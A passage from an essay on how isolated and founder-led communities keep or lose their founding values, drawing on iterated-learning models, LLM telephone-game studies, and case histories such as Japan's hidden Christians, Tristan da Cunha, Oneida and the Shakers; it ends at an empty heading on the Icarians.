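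Diversity can disappear faster under other assumptions. If the young learn from only five elders, chosen at random in each generation, then N in the formula is 5 and half the diversity is lost in about three generations, or 78 years. If the adults in a community of 50 copy one another afresh every year, each "generation" lasts one year and half the diversity is lost in 34 years. The argument from speed therefore holds only for people who copy their values once, when young, from the whole community.

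The direction of change is better evidence that something besides random copying is involved. Random copying favors no view over any other. If 80% of a community of 50 hold the founders' view, that share will typically shift by about 11 percentage points over a century, but on average it will neither rise nor fall, and there is an 80% chance that everyone will eventually hold the founders' view. Most kibbutzim, however, moved in the same direction, toward market wages, so something must have favored that change.

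Under this formula, a community that starts out unanimous would stay unanimous, because the formula doesn't include error or invention. Real groups do invent things, and isolation may not stop them. Mesoudi and Whiten describe a 1955 experiment in which Rose and Felton had groups discuss what they saw in ink blots. Groups whose members never changed came up with more new interpretations than groups that kept exchanging members, perhaps because people who moved could repeat what they had said before. Ink blots have no right answer and nothing was at stake, so the result is weak evidence about moral rules, but it is a reason to doubt that isolation alone keeps ideas unchanged.

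### Learners fill in the gaps

Values are harder to copy than an object such as a tower, because nobody can see another person's principles. A child has to guess them from what adults do and say. When that evidence fits more than one principle, the child's own leanings influence the guess.

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyzes what happens over many generations when each person learns from the one before. The paper is about language, but the mathematics does not depend on what people are learning. Each learner begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to every hypothesis before the learner has seen any evidence. A hypothesis with a high prior needs little evidence to be believed. The learner observes the previous person and uses Bayes' rule to update the prior into a new set of probabilities, called the posterior. The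 learner then adopts a hypothesis at random according to those probabilities, so one with a posterior of 70% is adopted 70% of the time. The next learner observes how this person acts on the adopted hypothesis, and the process repeats.

Griffiths and Kalish illustrate this with two languages, and their numbers also apply to the valley whose founders called for equal grain rations. Suppose the valley's children start with a prior of 60% for rations by need and 40% for equal rations. Each child sees an elder settle one dispute and infers which principle the elder holds. Half of all disputes come out the same way under either principle. In the other half, the elder's ruling fits her principle 95% of the time.

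A child who sees an uninformative ruling is left with the prior, a 40% chance of adopting equality. After a ruling that clearly fits equality, the chance is

(0.95 × 0.4) / (0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6) = 93%.

After a ruling that clearly fits need, a pupil has a 3% chance of adopting equality. An elder who believes in equality makes the three kinds of ruling 50%, 47.5% and 2.5% of the time, so her pupil has about a 64% chance of adopting equality. That pupil then teaches the next child.

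| Chance that the learner believes in equal rations | Founder taught equality | Founder taught need |
|---|---|---|
| 1st learner | 64% | 24% |
| 2nd learner | 50% | 34% |
| 3rd learner | 44% | 37% |
| 4th learner | 42% | 39% |
| 5th learner | 41% | 40% |

By the fifth learner, what the founder taught makes almost no difference. Both chains settle at 40%, the children's prior. Griffiths and Kalish prove that chains settle at the prior for any set of hypotheses and any amount of evidence passed between learners, provided that all learners share the same prior and that learners down the chain can eventually reach any hypothesis from any other. This happens because the founder's teaching enters the chain once, while the prior enters at every step. Once beliefs occur at the rates given by the prior, elders' rulings occur at the rates a child would expect from it, so the children's inferences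 on average reproduce the same proportions. In a large population, each belief's prior probability is also the share of people who hold it.

Griffiths and Kalish note that more evidence changes the speed of convergence but not the end point. In the valley, if each child sees one ruling, the founder's influence falls by 60% each generation. If each child sees five, it takes about six generations, or 150 years, to fall by half. With ten, it takes about 44 generations, or more than a thousand years. A child who grows up among believers sees far more than ten rulings. But these figures assume that the elders' mistakes are independent. If all the elders misjudge the same kind of case, a child who watches more elders learns the mistake more thoroughly.

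The result also changes if learners always adopt the hypothesis that looks most probable to them. With one ruling per child, about 95% of the valley's generations would then believe in rations by need, even though the children lean that way by only 60 to 40. Any prior preference for need between just over 50% and just under 95% gives the same result, so a leaning too slight to notice in one child can come to dominate a community. Griffiths and Kalish cite evidence that people often choose in proportion to the probabilities, as in the first version, but they regard the question as unsettled for language. It is also unsettled for values.

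Kalish and colleagues (2007), in *Iterated Learning*, tested the prediction with people who learned a mathematical relationship from one another's answers, and the chains did converge on the learners' own biases. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* reports experiments closer to values, set on an imaginary island with blue creatures called Hibbles and yellow ones called Glerks. The first participants read, for example, that purple berries are poisonous to Glerks and so unsafe for them to eat, which is a warning rather than a prohibition. Participants passed each of five such texts down chains of four people, completing 368 chains, and new norms emerged along the way. A community whose members tend to hear advice as a command could therefore acquire a rule its founders never made.

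This kind of change is mostly drift in the sense used here. Learners' leanings affect what they learn whether or not any argument supports those leanings, so founders who cared about reasons would have no cause to endorse the change. Founders are also unusual because they chose a way of life that most of their contemporaries did not want, and their descendants' leanings are likely to be more ordinary. A community with weak teaching would then slide back toward what most people find natural, even if it never met an outsider.

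### What the founders' own texts change

In these chains, each learner learns only from the previous one. Most lasting communities also have scriptures, rules or letters that every generation can read directly. A text that everyone reads affects every step of the chain, just as the prior does, so it changes the result. The proof still works if the prior is replaced with the prior updated by the text.

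Suppose the valley's founders left a written account of one dispute they clearly settled by equality, and readers trust it as much as they would trust a ruling they saw themselves. A believer in equality is 19 times as likely to make such a ruling as a believer in need. The account keeps the founders' influence from fading with time and raises the long-run share of believers in equality from 40% to 93%. Two such accounts raise it to 99.6%.

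These results depend on how readers interpret the text. If they think the case was exceptional, or that the old words meant something else, they might judge the text only twice as likely under equality as under need. The long-run share is then 57%. If the text seems to fit both principles equally well, the share returns to 40%. Disputes over interpretation, which a later section discusses, are in effect disputes over how much more likely the text is under one principle than the other. A community that relies mainly on memory, as the hidden Christians of Japan did, has less to check itself against.

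A record of what earlier generations did may not be enough to keep conventions stable. Mesoudi and Whiten describe an experiment by the economists Schotter and Sopher in which successive pairs of players each chose between two options without talking. The players earned money only if their choices matched, but one option paid the first player more and the other paid the second player more. Some pairs saw the full history of earlier choices and payoffs, and their choices kept fluctuating. Others got advice from the previous pair on what to choose and why, and they formed conventions that lasted for long periods, interrupted by short bursts of change. This suggests that founders who want later generations to follow their rulings should write down their reasons too.

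### Chains of language models

Large language models make it easier to run much longer chains. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts through 50 generations. They started with 20 texts written by people, including scientific abstracts, and ran each chain five times, with six models then in common use. At every step in a chain, the model got the same instruction, either to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it.

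The researchers scored every text for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length, then checked how well the score at the start of a chain predicted the score at the end. If it predicted nothing, chains that began with very different scores had converged on the same score, which the researchers call an attractor. Attraction was stronger when the instructions were more open-ended, and stronger for toxicity than for length. Texts at the end of a chain often differed significantly from those after a single step, so testing only one step would not have shown how the chain would end.

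These scores measure style. A polite paragraph in favor of equal rations and a polite paragraph against them could get the same four scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether a moral position survives 50 retellings. Perez and colleagues also avoid treating a model's tendencies as a prior in Griffiths and Kalish's sense, because they doubt that language models have priors as people do. *Searching for Structure* (2024) does use iterated learning, but it has even less to do with values. Its models passed on an invented language that started as random syllables, and each generation learned only part of it. In one resulting language, the words for one object end in "su", for two in "pepi" and for three in "pitite".

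Two studies from the autumn of 2026 look at positions and values, but neither used a chain of generations. *Stance Drift* (2026) measures whether a speaker's stance survives when a language model rewrites the message. The remedies the researchers tried helped only to a limited extent. For future work, they propose sending messages through several models in a row to find out whether the distortion accumulates and whether it settles at a stable end point. Griffiths and Kalish answered the same two questions for their idealized learners.

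In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), language models played people whose values came from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, and discussed value-laden topics with one another. Few of the simulated people changed their values by the study's measure, yet the population ended up with a different mix of values from the survey's. The largest shift was toward what the survey calls survival values, which put economic and physical security first, and it went in the same direction in every model tested. These findings could both hold if a model misrepresents a person's values from the start and then keeps misrepresenting them in the same way. Checking each member for changes of mind would not catch this error, because the founding values would have been wrong from the first generation.

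## Communities cut off from the outside world

A community that makes mistakes in passing down its founders' teaching can correct them if someone outside still has the original. Japan's hidden Christians had nobody to consult after their last priests died in the mid-seventeenth century, and they met no other priests until 1865. The Catholic Church kept its own version of what the missionaries taught, so historians can compare it with what the hidden Christians passed down.

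### Christians without priests

Catholic missionaries began work in Japan in 1549. By 1614, when the Tokugawa government banned Christianity, perhaps 2% of the population had converted. The authorities expelled most of the missionaries and killed thousands of believers. Nosco (1993), in *Secrecy and the Transmission of Tradition*, estimates that up to 150,000 Christians went underground, most of them poorly instructed in the faith. The last active priest probably died in 1644.

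A shortage of clergy had prepared Japan's Christians to manage without priests. Even in 1614 there were only about 144 clergy for perhaps 300,000 Christians, or roughly one for every 2,000. The mission had therefore trained lay helpers to teach, visit the sick and bury the dead, in roles modeled on those in Zen temples. Catholic doctrine also lets a layperson baptize in an emergency, but only a priest can absolve sins or celebrate the Eucharist, the rite of bread and wine central to Catholic worship. After the priests had gone, lay leaders kept doing the tasks they already had. In place of confession, they used a text the mission had printed in 1603 on how to obtain forgiveness through repentance alone.

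Such offices still existed two centuries later. Hayashi Kichizo, who led the community at Urakami, near Nagasaki, described them after his arrest in 1856. One official taught the feast days and what was good and evil, another made announcements, and a third visited the faithful. Nosco notes that leaders' duties overlapped so that the community would lose as little knowledge as possible if one of them died suddenly. Harrington (1980) writes in *The Kakure Kirishitan and Their Place in Japan's Religious Tradition* that the baptizer on the island of Ikitsuki was usually a farmer or fisherman. He had to know the words of the baptismal prayer, and his neighbors had to think him holy.

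These communities were isolated from the Church but not from the rest of Japanese society. The law required every household to register at a Buddhist temple, and the hidden Christians went to temple services and had Buddhist funerals. They were also less well hidden than they thought. In 1805 officials uncovered about 5,200 Christians in four villages after some peasants offered a slaughtered cow at a Buddhist altar. Nosco finds it implausible that local officials and priests had known nothing about so many people. He suggests that they had little reason to look, because discovering a large community would have exposed their own earlier negligence.

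### What they still knew in 1865

Prayers changed much less when the people reciting them understood the words. The missionaries had translated the Lord's Prayer into Japanese, and two communities with no contact between them both preserved it closely. Some Christians had the Hail Mary only in Latin. On Ikitsuki its opening, "Ave Maria gratia plena", became "Ante Mariya karassa binno", which means nothing in any language. Other foreign words became similar-sounding Japanese ones. *Yukarisucha*, the Eucharist, became *yokashichiya*, or "eight days seven nights". Learners in transmission experiments also fill gaps with something familiar.

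Familiar ideas also entered the hidden Christians' stories. In their version of the flood, God warns a character named Pope-Martyr that waves will destroy the earth if the eyes of the temple's guardian dogs turn red. Children paint the eyes red as a prank, and Pope-Martyr escapes in a canoe with his six children. *Kakure Kirishitan* (1993) describes a similar change in the idea of God. Believers gave him a hundred forms, which placed him above Kannon, a Buddhist figure of mercy who has 33.

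Some objects survived but took on new uses. Early converts had whipped themselves with bundles of hemp rope as penance. On Ikitsuki, people still made the bundles during Lent, adding a strand a day until they had 46, but used them to cure the sick and drive out demons. They also had sixteen small pieces of wood, fifteen of which stood for the events Catholics contemplate while saying the rosary. At monthly meetings, members drew the pieces to learn their fortunes.

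It is harder to say how much doctrine survived. The French missionaries who met the hidden Christians in 1865 found that many had a sound grasp of the Trinity, the commandments and the end of the world, though ordinary members often knew little. Harrington, by contrast, reports that hidden Christians lacked or misunderstood the ideas of the Trinity, a single all-powerful creator and the meaning of Christ's death. Much of the disagreement may come from who left the hidden communities and who stayed. The missionaries described people who had come to them, while Harrington relies largely on field studies from the 1950s of communities that had stayed away. If the best-instructed believers were the most likely to rejoin the Church, the people later researchers studied would have known less than the average hidden Christian of 1865.

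Nosco argues that practices outlasted their meaning because in a secret society keeping the secret becomes a source of meaning in itself, whereas people in an open society can ask why they do something. He also cites the historian Kataoka Yakichi, who thought that the Buddhist disguise gradually became a ritual in its own right because people forgot it was a disguise.

### Why many refused to return

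On March 17, 1865, a small group from Urakami came to the new Catholic church in Nagasaki. Three women knelt beside Father Bernard Petitjean and whispered that their hearts were the same as his. About 2,600 others came forward over the following months. A baptizer whom the French called Pierre tested the priests by asking whether they recognized the great chief of the Kingdom of Rome and whether they had children. He accepted them as successors of the first missionaries only after they answered correctly.

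Pierre's questions show that his community had preserved a way to recognize legitimate authority for more than two hundred years without any chance to use it. Yet Nosco thinks that probably no more than half of the hidden Christians rejoined the Church. Harrington estimates that about 35,000 refused.

They gave various reasons. The new priests were French, and many Japanese thought, fairly or not, that they looked down on Japanese culture, which the earlier Portuguese and Spanish missionaries had generally respected. The priests also told people to remove the Buddhist and Shinto altars from their homes, and many refused. Turnbull (1996) notes in *Diversity or Apostasy?* that the first converts had zealously destroyed Buddhist altars and ancestral tablets. Their descendants, who according to Harrington felt a duty to carry on their ancestors' teachings, were now defending such altars. They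 had stayed loyal to the founders while reversing one of the founders' most conspicuous practices.

The refusal also continued after the ban ended in 1873 and the danger had passed. According to MLIT, Japan's ministry of land and transport, the separate communities still had more than 30,000 members in the early Showa era, which began in 1926. They have declined steeply since, as members aged and society changed.

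By the missionaries' standards, most of the change in doctrine was drift, since it came from forgetting and habits of disguise. The refusal to rejoin the Catholic Church is harder to classify. Some of those who refused had presumably listened to the priests and compared them with what they knew of their ancestors' faith, as Pierre did, and reached the opposite conclusion. But the founders had taught obedience to Rome, so by their standards that conclusion was wrong.

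### Equality on Tristan da Cunha

Tristan da Cunha is an island in the South Atlantic, about 1,450 miles from the nearest inhabited place. Britain stationed soldiers there in 1816, partly because it feared the French would try to rescue Napoleon from St. Helena, and withdrew them a year later. Three men stayed behind: William Glass, a Scottish corporal who had his wife and two children with him, and two English stonemasons. In November 1817 they signed an agreement to own all stock and stores equally, divide profits equally and each do his share of the work. They also agreed that, to keep the peace, no member would "assume any superiority whatsoever".

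One of the signers left for good within two years, and visitors soon called Glass the governor. Shipwrecked sailors joined the settlement, and in 1827 several women came from St. Helena. After Glass died, most of the islanders emigrated, and by the end of 1857 only 28 people remained. But the principle of equality lasted. When a British prince visited in 1867, the Dutch sailor who acted as the islanders' spokesman said he himself was in no way superior to the others.

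The Norwegian sociologist Peter Munch spent four months on Tristan da Cunha in 1937 and 1938. His *Sociology of Tristan da Cunha* describes the islanders, descended from eight men and seven women, as an "absolutely co-operative unit" founded on equality, and reports that they farmed land they held in common. His *Culture and Superculture in a Displaced Community* (1964) identifies equality, the absence of government and common property as ideals of the first settlers, and concludes that the first two had persisted. The two accounts differ on property, but both could be right if the land remained common while most other goods came to belong to households.

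The islanders' idea of equality seems to have changed. *Atomism and Social Integration* (Munch and Marske, 1981) describes a society of separate households held together by individual friendships and favors. Peaceful Societies (2006), a university website on nonviolent communities, says that several people might own a boat or some cattle together, and that neighbors help one another with particular jobs. It also quotes Munch and Marske's observation that nobody feels "any obligation to the community as a whole". The signers of 1817 had promised one another equal shares in a joint business, whereas their successors were equal because each was "his own master and nobody's servant".

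In 1961, a volcanic eruption forced all the islanders to move to England, severely testing their attachment to this way of life. Peaceful Societies' *Tristan Islanders* recounts that the British government decided the next year to keep them there permanently. The islanders were not used to acting as a group, but they chose a few people to send petitions. When officials did not answer, the islanders held a meeting and made clear that they would find their own way home. The government gave in, and they returned in 1963. Munch took this as proof of their commitment to equality and nonviolence, though homesickness would also explain their determination.

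Other evidence suggests the island was never as equal as its ideal. Peaceful Societies (2016) summarizes work by the historian Lance van Sittert, who used visitors' reports from the first half of the twentieth century. He describes a light-skinned elite who spoke with contempt of "the poor", and darker-skinned families who had trouble finding marriage partners and so stayed poor. In the 1930s a missionary, Harold Wilde, locked all donated goods in a storehouse. When he left in 1937, the chief islander kept it locked on the advice of his mother, who thought an open store attracted the lazy. Wilde returned that December on the same ship that brought Munch, whose private diary, according to van Sittert, gives a harsher picture of the island than his published work.

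The website's reviewer thinks van Sittert dismisses ethnographers too sweepingly, but van Sittert's examples are specific, and some of his evidence comes from Munch himself. There therefore seems to be better evidence that the Tristan islanders believed in equality than that they lived as equals.

### A short rule and a long creed

A large population was not enough to protect the founding values of the Japanese Christians. One missionary estimated in 1865 that there were 20,000 Christians in and near Nagasaki alone, but they had far more to remember than the islanders of Tristan. A child on Tristan could learn in a sentence that nobody is above anyone else, and then watch adults act on it when a crew launched a boat or a family gave away meat. The Japanese Christians had to pass on doctrines such as the Trinity, which a child could not learn by watching the neighbors.

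A better comparison is between two sacraments within the Japanese communities, because the people, the persecution and the number of generations were the same for both. The communities baptized their children in every generation, and baptism is the sacrament they preserved most faithfully. They had no way to celebrate the Eucharist, and in some places even its name became unintelligible. Regular use probably helped preserve baptism, as did the missionaries' teaching that it was necessary for salvation, but the evidence is not enough to separate the two effects.

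The comparison also favors Tristan because its founding value, equality, is vaguer than Christian doctrine. Vague values are easier to keep, partly because departures from them are harder to detect. Anyone with a catechism can list the hidden Christians' errors, but "equality" can describe both a joint business and a group of independent households.

### Lost skills in Tasmania

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia thousands of years ago. Archaeologists have found that Tasmanians later stopped making bone tools and largely stopped eating fish. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that isolation had left too few people to maintain difficult skills.

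In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but they vary, and now and then a pupil surpasses the master. Let α be how far the most common result falls short of the master's skill, and β a measure of how widely results vary. With the distribution Henrich assumes, the best of N pupils differs from the master on average by

−α + β(0.58 + ln N).

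If α is 14 and β is 2, the best of 100 pupils ends up 3.6 points below the master, while the best of 1,000 ends up about 1 point above. The skill improves from one generation to the next if there are more than about 600 learners and declines if there are fewer. An isolated group with too few learners cannot compensate by learning from its neighbors.

The sharp threshold is a weakness of the model. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay on the economist Robin Hanson's views, quotes the anthropologist Robert Boyd, who calls the model "very stylised" because technology in it either grows without limit or falls to zero. When the psychologist Alex Mesoudi accounted for complicated things taking longer to learn, extra people still helped, but each addition helped less. Other critics dispute the history, arguing that Tasmanians may have given up fishing because other food gave them more for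 the same effort. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that hunter-gatherers' tools depend more on their environment than on their population size.

Even if Henrich is right about tools, values differ from them in ways that matter to his model. Pupils can see whose basket holds water and copy that person, but they cannot see whose idea of equality is closest to the founders'. People also notice when they have lost a skill, but may not notice when they have lost a value. And many values take no great talent to learn, so the copy need not be worse than the original. The model fits best where a value depends on expert knowledge, as with Catholic theology, much of which the hidden Christians lost after they lost the experts.

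### Swiss towns that kept a habit of cooperation

Values can also last for centuries among people who trade, travel and fight with their neighbors. Rustagi (2024), in *Historical Self-Governance and Norms of Cooperation*, found evidence of this in Switzerland. In 1218 the last duke of Zaehringen, one of the noble dynasties that ruled the country, died without an heir. The lands he had held for the Holy Roman Emperor left the nobility's control, and their citizens began to govern themselves. Some remote Alpine areas did so independently. Most other places remained under feudal rule until Napoleon's reforms of 1803. Because the duke's death was an accident, the towns it freed had not been selected for being more cooperative.

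Rustagi had 262 people from 174 municipalities play a game with an anonymous Swiss partner. Each player had 100 francs and could put any amount of it into a common pot. The pot grew by half, and the two players split it equally. Each franc in the pot returned 75 centimes to the giver and 75 to the partner, so the pair gained from giving but the giver lost. Players also stated how much they would contribute in response to each of eleven possible contributions by the partner, from 0 to 100 francs. This measures their willingness to match others separately from their guesses about what others will do.

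Each player's score was the correlation between their own contribution and their partner's. A score of 1 means a player always gave more when the partner did, and free riders score close to 0. The average was 0.83 in municipalities that had governed themselves before 1803 and 0.43 in the others. Among places within 15 kilometers of the old Zaehringen border, the gap was still 0.30, though with a wide margin of error.

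All these municipalities have governed themselves since the nineteenth century, yet the gap in cooperation has lasted. Rustagi's main explanation is that parents passed the norm on to their children. People who had moved away from a historically self-governing municipality were more cooperative than other migrants living in the same canton. Practice may also have helped, because the historically self-governing municipalities still hold twice as many local referendums and initiatives as the rest.

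Goods and ideas moved freely through the Swiss towns, but families rarely moved, and Rustagi treats low migration as a condition for the norm to survive. The study shows that a community can pass on a way of treating other people without shutting out the world. However, the norm was a general disposition that no founder had written down and nobody measured in the Middle Ages, so the study cannot show how closely today's version matches the original.

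### Hanson's case for competition

Hanson thinks the greater danger to values comes from too little competition between cultures. People copy the behavior and values of those with prestige, usually without being able to tell which are useful. He argues that this did little harm in the past because cultures with bad habits shrank or died and others took their place. A single person or firm can try out a new tool, but a whole community has to adopt norms about marriage or children together, so only competition among many communities can reveal which norms work.

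In a passage quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Hanson argues that this process has broken down over roughly the last century. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into a single culture shared by the world's elites. With peace, health and wealth, cultures hardly ever die. Activists also push through large changes that have little to do with whether a society can sustain itself. In *Old Folks See Culture Change*, he adds that nobody chooses these changes in advance or evaluates them afterward. He expects a culture that drifts without correction to get worse, because most possible cultures would work badly, and he takes falling birth rates as a sign that this is happening.

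Hanson expects insular groups with many children, such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews, to do better. They keep their children from joining the wider culture, and they grow. A group of a million that doubles every twenty years would pass a billion in two centuries. He predicts that the descendants of such groups will repopulate the earth after the present civilization declines.

This prediction is about survival and implies little about whether communities keep their founding values. The hidden Christians lived under harsher selection than almost any modern community, since discovery could mean death. That pressure favored whatever looked Buddhist, and over generations the disguise became part of the faith. On Tristan, where no rival culture threatened the settlers for more than a century, the founding ideal lasted in some form. Two cases cannot refute a theory about thousands of cultures,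 but they show that selection can preserve a community by changing what it believes.

Some critics doubt the predicted decline. Hanson relies on economic models in which a shrinking population produces fewer new ideas, but Charles Jones, the economist behind the main model, says his results are not a forecast. Boyd thinks universities and laboratories have made innovation less dependent on population size. Hanson replies that Boyd probably does not know the relevant economics. He concedes that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going, though it would not restore competition between cultures.

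A more basic objection concerns the standard for judging such change bad. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a response to Hanson's 2024 talk, points out that if the Amish replace today's liberal societies, selection will have worked just as it should. Hanson asks his audience to look at culture from the outside, but the losses he warns of, in liberty, innovation and the achievements of present civilization, are losses only to someone who already values those things. He also says that the outcome he expects is not an existential disaster, since humanity would survive it.

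Hanson could answer that people are entitled to judge by their own values, and that a culture that dies out cannot preserve any of them. But this treats survival as a means of preserving values, and a culture might have to give up what it cares about in order to survive. In a community with founders, whether that sacrifice is acceptable depends on what the founders wanted. The missionaries in Japan had praised martyrs, and might have preferred a smaller Church that died out to a larger one whose prayers nobody understood.

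## Authority after the founder

The hidden Christians lost their priests to persecution. Any community that lasts long enough also loses its founder, and its members must then settle who has the authority to decide when they disagree about what the founder wanted. The early twentieth-century sociologists Max Weber and Robert Michels explained what tends to happen next, and their explanations lead to different expectations about whether communities keep their founding values.

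### Weber: from a person to an office

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922), Weber calls this kind of founder's power charismatic authority. Followers obey because they believe the leader has exceptional or even superhuman gifts, and the authority works the same way whether or not they are right. A charismatic leader can overrule precedent and scripture. Members of the leader's circle have no salaries, fixed duties or promotions. But a leader who goes for long without benefiting the followers is likely to lose them.

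Nobody can inherit such authority unchanged. *The Types of Authority and Imperative Co-ordination*, a chapter of the same book, describes how it becomes more ordinary, a process Weber calls routinization. Followers want the group to continue. The leader's closest helpers want this even more, because their position depends on it. They also want things the early days denied them, such as a normal family life and a secure income.

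Weber lists six ways to find a successor. A group can search for someone with prescribed signs, as Tibetan Buddhists do for a new Dalai Lama, or draw lots or consult oracles. It can accept the leader's own choice or let the leader's staff choose. It can turn to the leader's family, or transfer power by a ritual such as ordination. Whichever it picks, people end up obeying a procedure, a bloodline or an office as well as a person. Meanwhile the leader's staff become officials with regular incomes, and recruits have to pass tests.

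Weber thought followers could share everything only in the early stages, while a leader who stood outside ordinary life held them together. If he is right, communities should first abandon the parts of the founder's teaching that clash most with family life and steady income, and do so soon after the founder dies or leaves. The founder's vision should then survive mainly as prestige attached to an office or a family.

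### Michels: from servants to masters

Michels studied socialist parties and trade unions, which preached equality but were run by a few people. In *Oligarchy*, a reprint of extracts from his book *Political Parties*, he begins by arguing that a thousand people cannot settle daily business in an assembly, so they elect delegates, whom they try to control at first. Italian farm workers required a four-fifths majority to elect a league's chief, and he could not negotiate wages until every member had signed his authorization. But as the work grows more complicated, members can no longer check it, and they reelect delegates out of habit.

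Officials then defend their positions by demanding discipline, calling their rivals incompetent and making newcomers wait. In the German Socialist Party, a member of eight or ten years' standing could still count as "young". The encyclopedia entry *Oligarchy, Iron Law of* adds that these leaders had an interest in the growth and survival of the organization itself.

By this account, officials would keep the founder's language but put the organization and their own positions first. Changes in values would start at the top, and ordinary members would rarely be able to stop them.

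Small communes are not an ideal test of Michels's theory of oligarchy, since he accepted that members could control their delegates on a very small scale. The political scientist John D. May argues in *Democracy, Organization, Michels* (2013) that Michels thought organization and democracy were compatible. Oligarchy also does not always lead a group away from its founding values. Michels reports that revolutionary socialists in Germany wanted a strong executive to protect the party from recruits whose ideas they considered unsound.

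### Oneida becomes a company

John Humphrey Noyes founded the Oneida Community in central New York State in 1848. He and his followers believed people could become free of sin in this life. They held all property in common and practiced "complex marriage", in which all adults considered themselves married to one another and exclusive couples were forbidden. *Silverware, Sex, and Stirpicults* (2023) treats these two practices as the community's foundations.

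Noyes tried to make his son Theodore his successor, which combined two of Weber's methods of succession, the leader's choice and inheritance. The attempt failed because Theodore was less devout and more inclined to monogamy than his father had realized. Weber points out that followers still have to recognize the heir a leader names.

By the late 1870s many of the founding members were old or dead. VCU Libraries' *The Oneida Community* recounts that many younger members wanted exclusive marriages. Members also disagreed about when adults should initiate children into sex, a practice that exposed Noyes to prosecution. John Mears, a professor at nearby Hamilton College, called a protest meeting that 47 clergymen attended. Noyes fled to Canada in late June 1879 after an adviser warned him that the authorities were about to arrest him for statutory rape. Two months later he sent word that complex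 marriage should end, and the practice ended on August 28.

Members gave up the community's most distinctive practice on the instructions of its founder, Noyes, and endorsed the change in the same sense that Maharaj Ji's followers endorsed the closing of their communal houses. But Noyes was a fugitive when he gave the instruction, and the young had already been asking for the change.

Common property took longer to end. On June 25, 1880, the member William Hinds proposed a resolution that led to a commission on the community's future. According to Robertson (1972), in *Frankl Wayland-Smith discusses the decision to establish the Oneida Community Limited*, the commission chose "Dr. Noyes" as its chairman. This was evidently Theodore, a physician, so the son who had failed as his father's successor helped to arrange the end of his father's system. Members voted that year to transfer the property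 to a company in which they would hold shares, and it began business on January 1, 1881.

An undated note among papers at Syracuse University Library praises the "harmonious way" in which members discussed the plan, but *Silverware, Sex, and Stirpicults* describes a community in turmoil. Both could be accurate if members who had quarreled over marriage and leadership found it easier to agree about shares.

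Some of the old concern for members survived. The settlement guaranteed the community's children an education, and a woman, Harriet Joslyn, sat on the company's board in 1904 and chaired it during the First World War. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *The Kingdom of God Has Come* (1974) reports that the founder's grandson still ran the company, which had assets of more than $70 million. The company's *First Hundred Years* credits the second generation with "perhaps more practical ideals".

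Weber's account fits Oneida well. The community first gave up complex marriage, the practice that conflicted most with ordinary family life, and then common property, while the Noyes name kept its prestige. Michels is right about the result, since the organization outlived its purpose and survived as a tableware maker, but wrong about who wanted the change. Young members and hostile clergymen pressed for marriage, and the leader had resisted it.

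### The Shakers keep the hardest rule

Ann Lee, an English visionary who emigrated to America, founded the Shakers, a celibate Christian movement that grew out of the Quakers. After she died in 1784, her successors gathered converts into villages that held property in common under elders and eldresses. Full members signed a legal covenant. Commonweal describes the *Testimonies* of 1816, in which Shakers collected eyewitness accounts of Lee, full of parables and miracles. In 1821 the leadership produced a written code, the Millennial Laws.

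Lee's personal authority passed into offices, written texts and contracts, much as Weber would expect. But the Shakers did not return to ordinary family life. Michigan Public's *The Stewards Of A Disappearing Faith* (2016) says that 6,000 Shakers had given up marriage, sex and worldly possessions at the group's peak in the mid-nineteenth century. Celibacy is probably the hardest of these rules to reconcile with ordinary life, and the Shakers have kept it for the 242 years since Lee died.

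The celibacy rule helped select people who would keep it. Shakers raised orphans and the children of converts, but nobody became a full member without choosing celibacy. The rule also made membership harder to maintain. If members stayed for 40 years on average, a society of 6,000 needed 150 recruits a year to stay the same size.

The Los Angeles Times' *Vanishing Shakers Leave Lasting Legacy* reports that no more than 1,000 Shakers remained by 1905. The village at Canterbury, New Hampshire, had shrunk from 400 people to 100. By 1950, it had 16 sisters, aged 46 to 83. In 1957, after months of prayer, three eldresses closed the covenant to new members.

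The Shakers at Sabbathday Lake, in Maine, took in recruits, but Eldress Bertha of Canterbury refused to recognize them as Shakers because they had not signed the covenant. Both sides could claim to be faithful to the founder, Ann Lee, since she had made converts herself and the eldresses held offices that had grown out of her authority.

The closing is hard to explain by Michels's theory, which predicts that officials will keep their organization alive. The eldresses may have wanted to protect the faith from half-hearted recruits, even at the expense of its survival, or to protect the society's property from newcomers. Only the second motive would fit his theory, and their months of prayer are consistent with either.

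WOKV's *Sister June Carpenter, one of the few remaining Shakers, dies in Maine* (2026) reports that Carpenter, a librarian who had cataloged the village's records, died on November 3, 2026, at 88. She joined in 1989, so under the eldresses' ruling she was never a Shaker. Her death leaves two members, Brother Arnold Hadd and Sister April Baxter, who joined in 2025, and a novice, Mac Imes.

### Amana votes to keep its church

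The people of the Amana Colonies in Iowa belonged to a German religious movement that began in 1714. They believed God spoke through certain inspired members. Christian Metz, the inspired leader who brought them to America, died in 1867, and Barbara Landmann, the last member they accepted as inspired, died in 1883. Elders then governed without a living prophet. Jonathan Andelson's chapter in *When prophets die*, a collection edited by Miller, treats the later authority of the Amana Society as Metz's legacy.

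In 1932 members voted to end communal property, but they kept the church, the shared land and the custom of burying people in the order they died.

Whether members kept their founding values depends on which founders count. The movement was founded in 1714 but adopted common property only in the 1840s, in America. By the first founders' standards, members gave up an arrangement and kept the faith it served, which looks like endorsed change. Common property was closer to a core value for Metz's generation, so abandoning it was a greater departure from their values. By the time members gave it up, they had lived communally for almost ninety years, long enough for sharing to acquire religious meaning of its own, as the burial custom suggests.

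The loss of the last prophet cannot have been the immediate cause, because common property lasted another 49 years. The loss may still have made the vote possible, since a living prophet could have forbidden the change in God's name, while the elders could only interpret old messages. The vote also came during the Great Depression, so money is an obvious possible cause, but the timing alone does not show how much of the decision was economic.

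### The Icarians expel their founder

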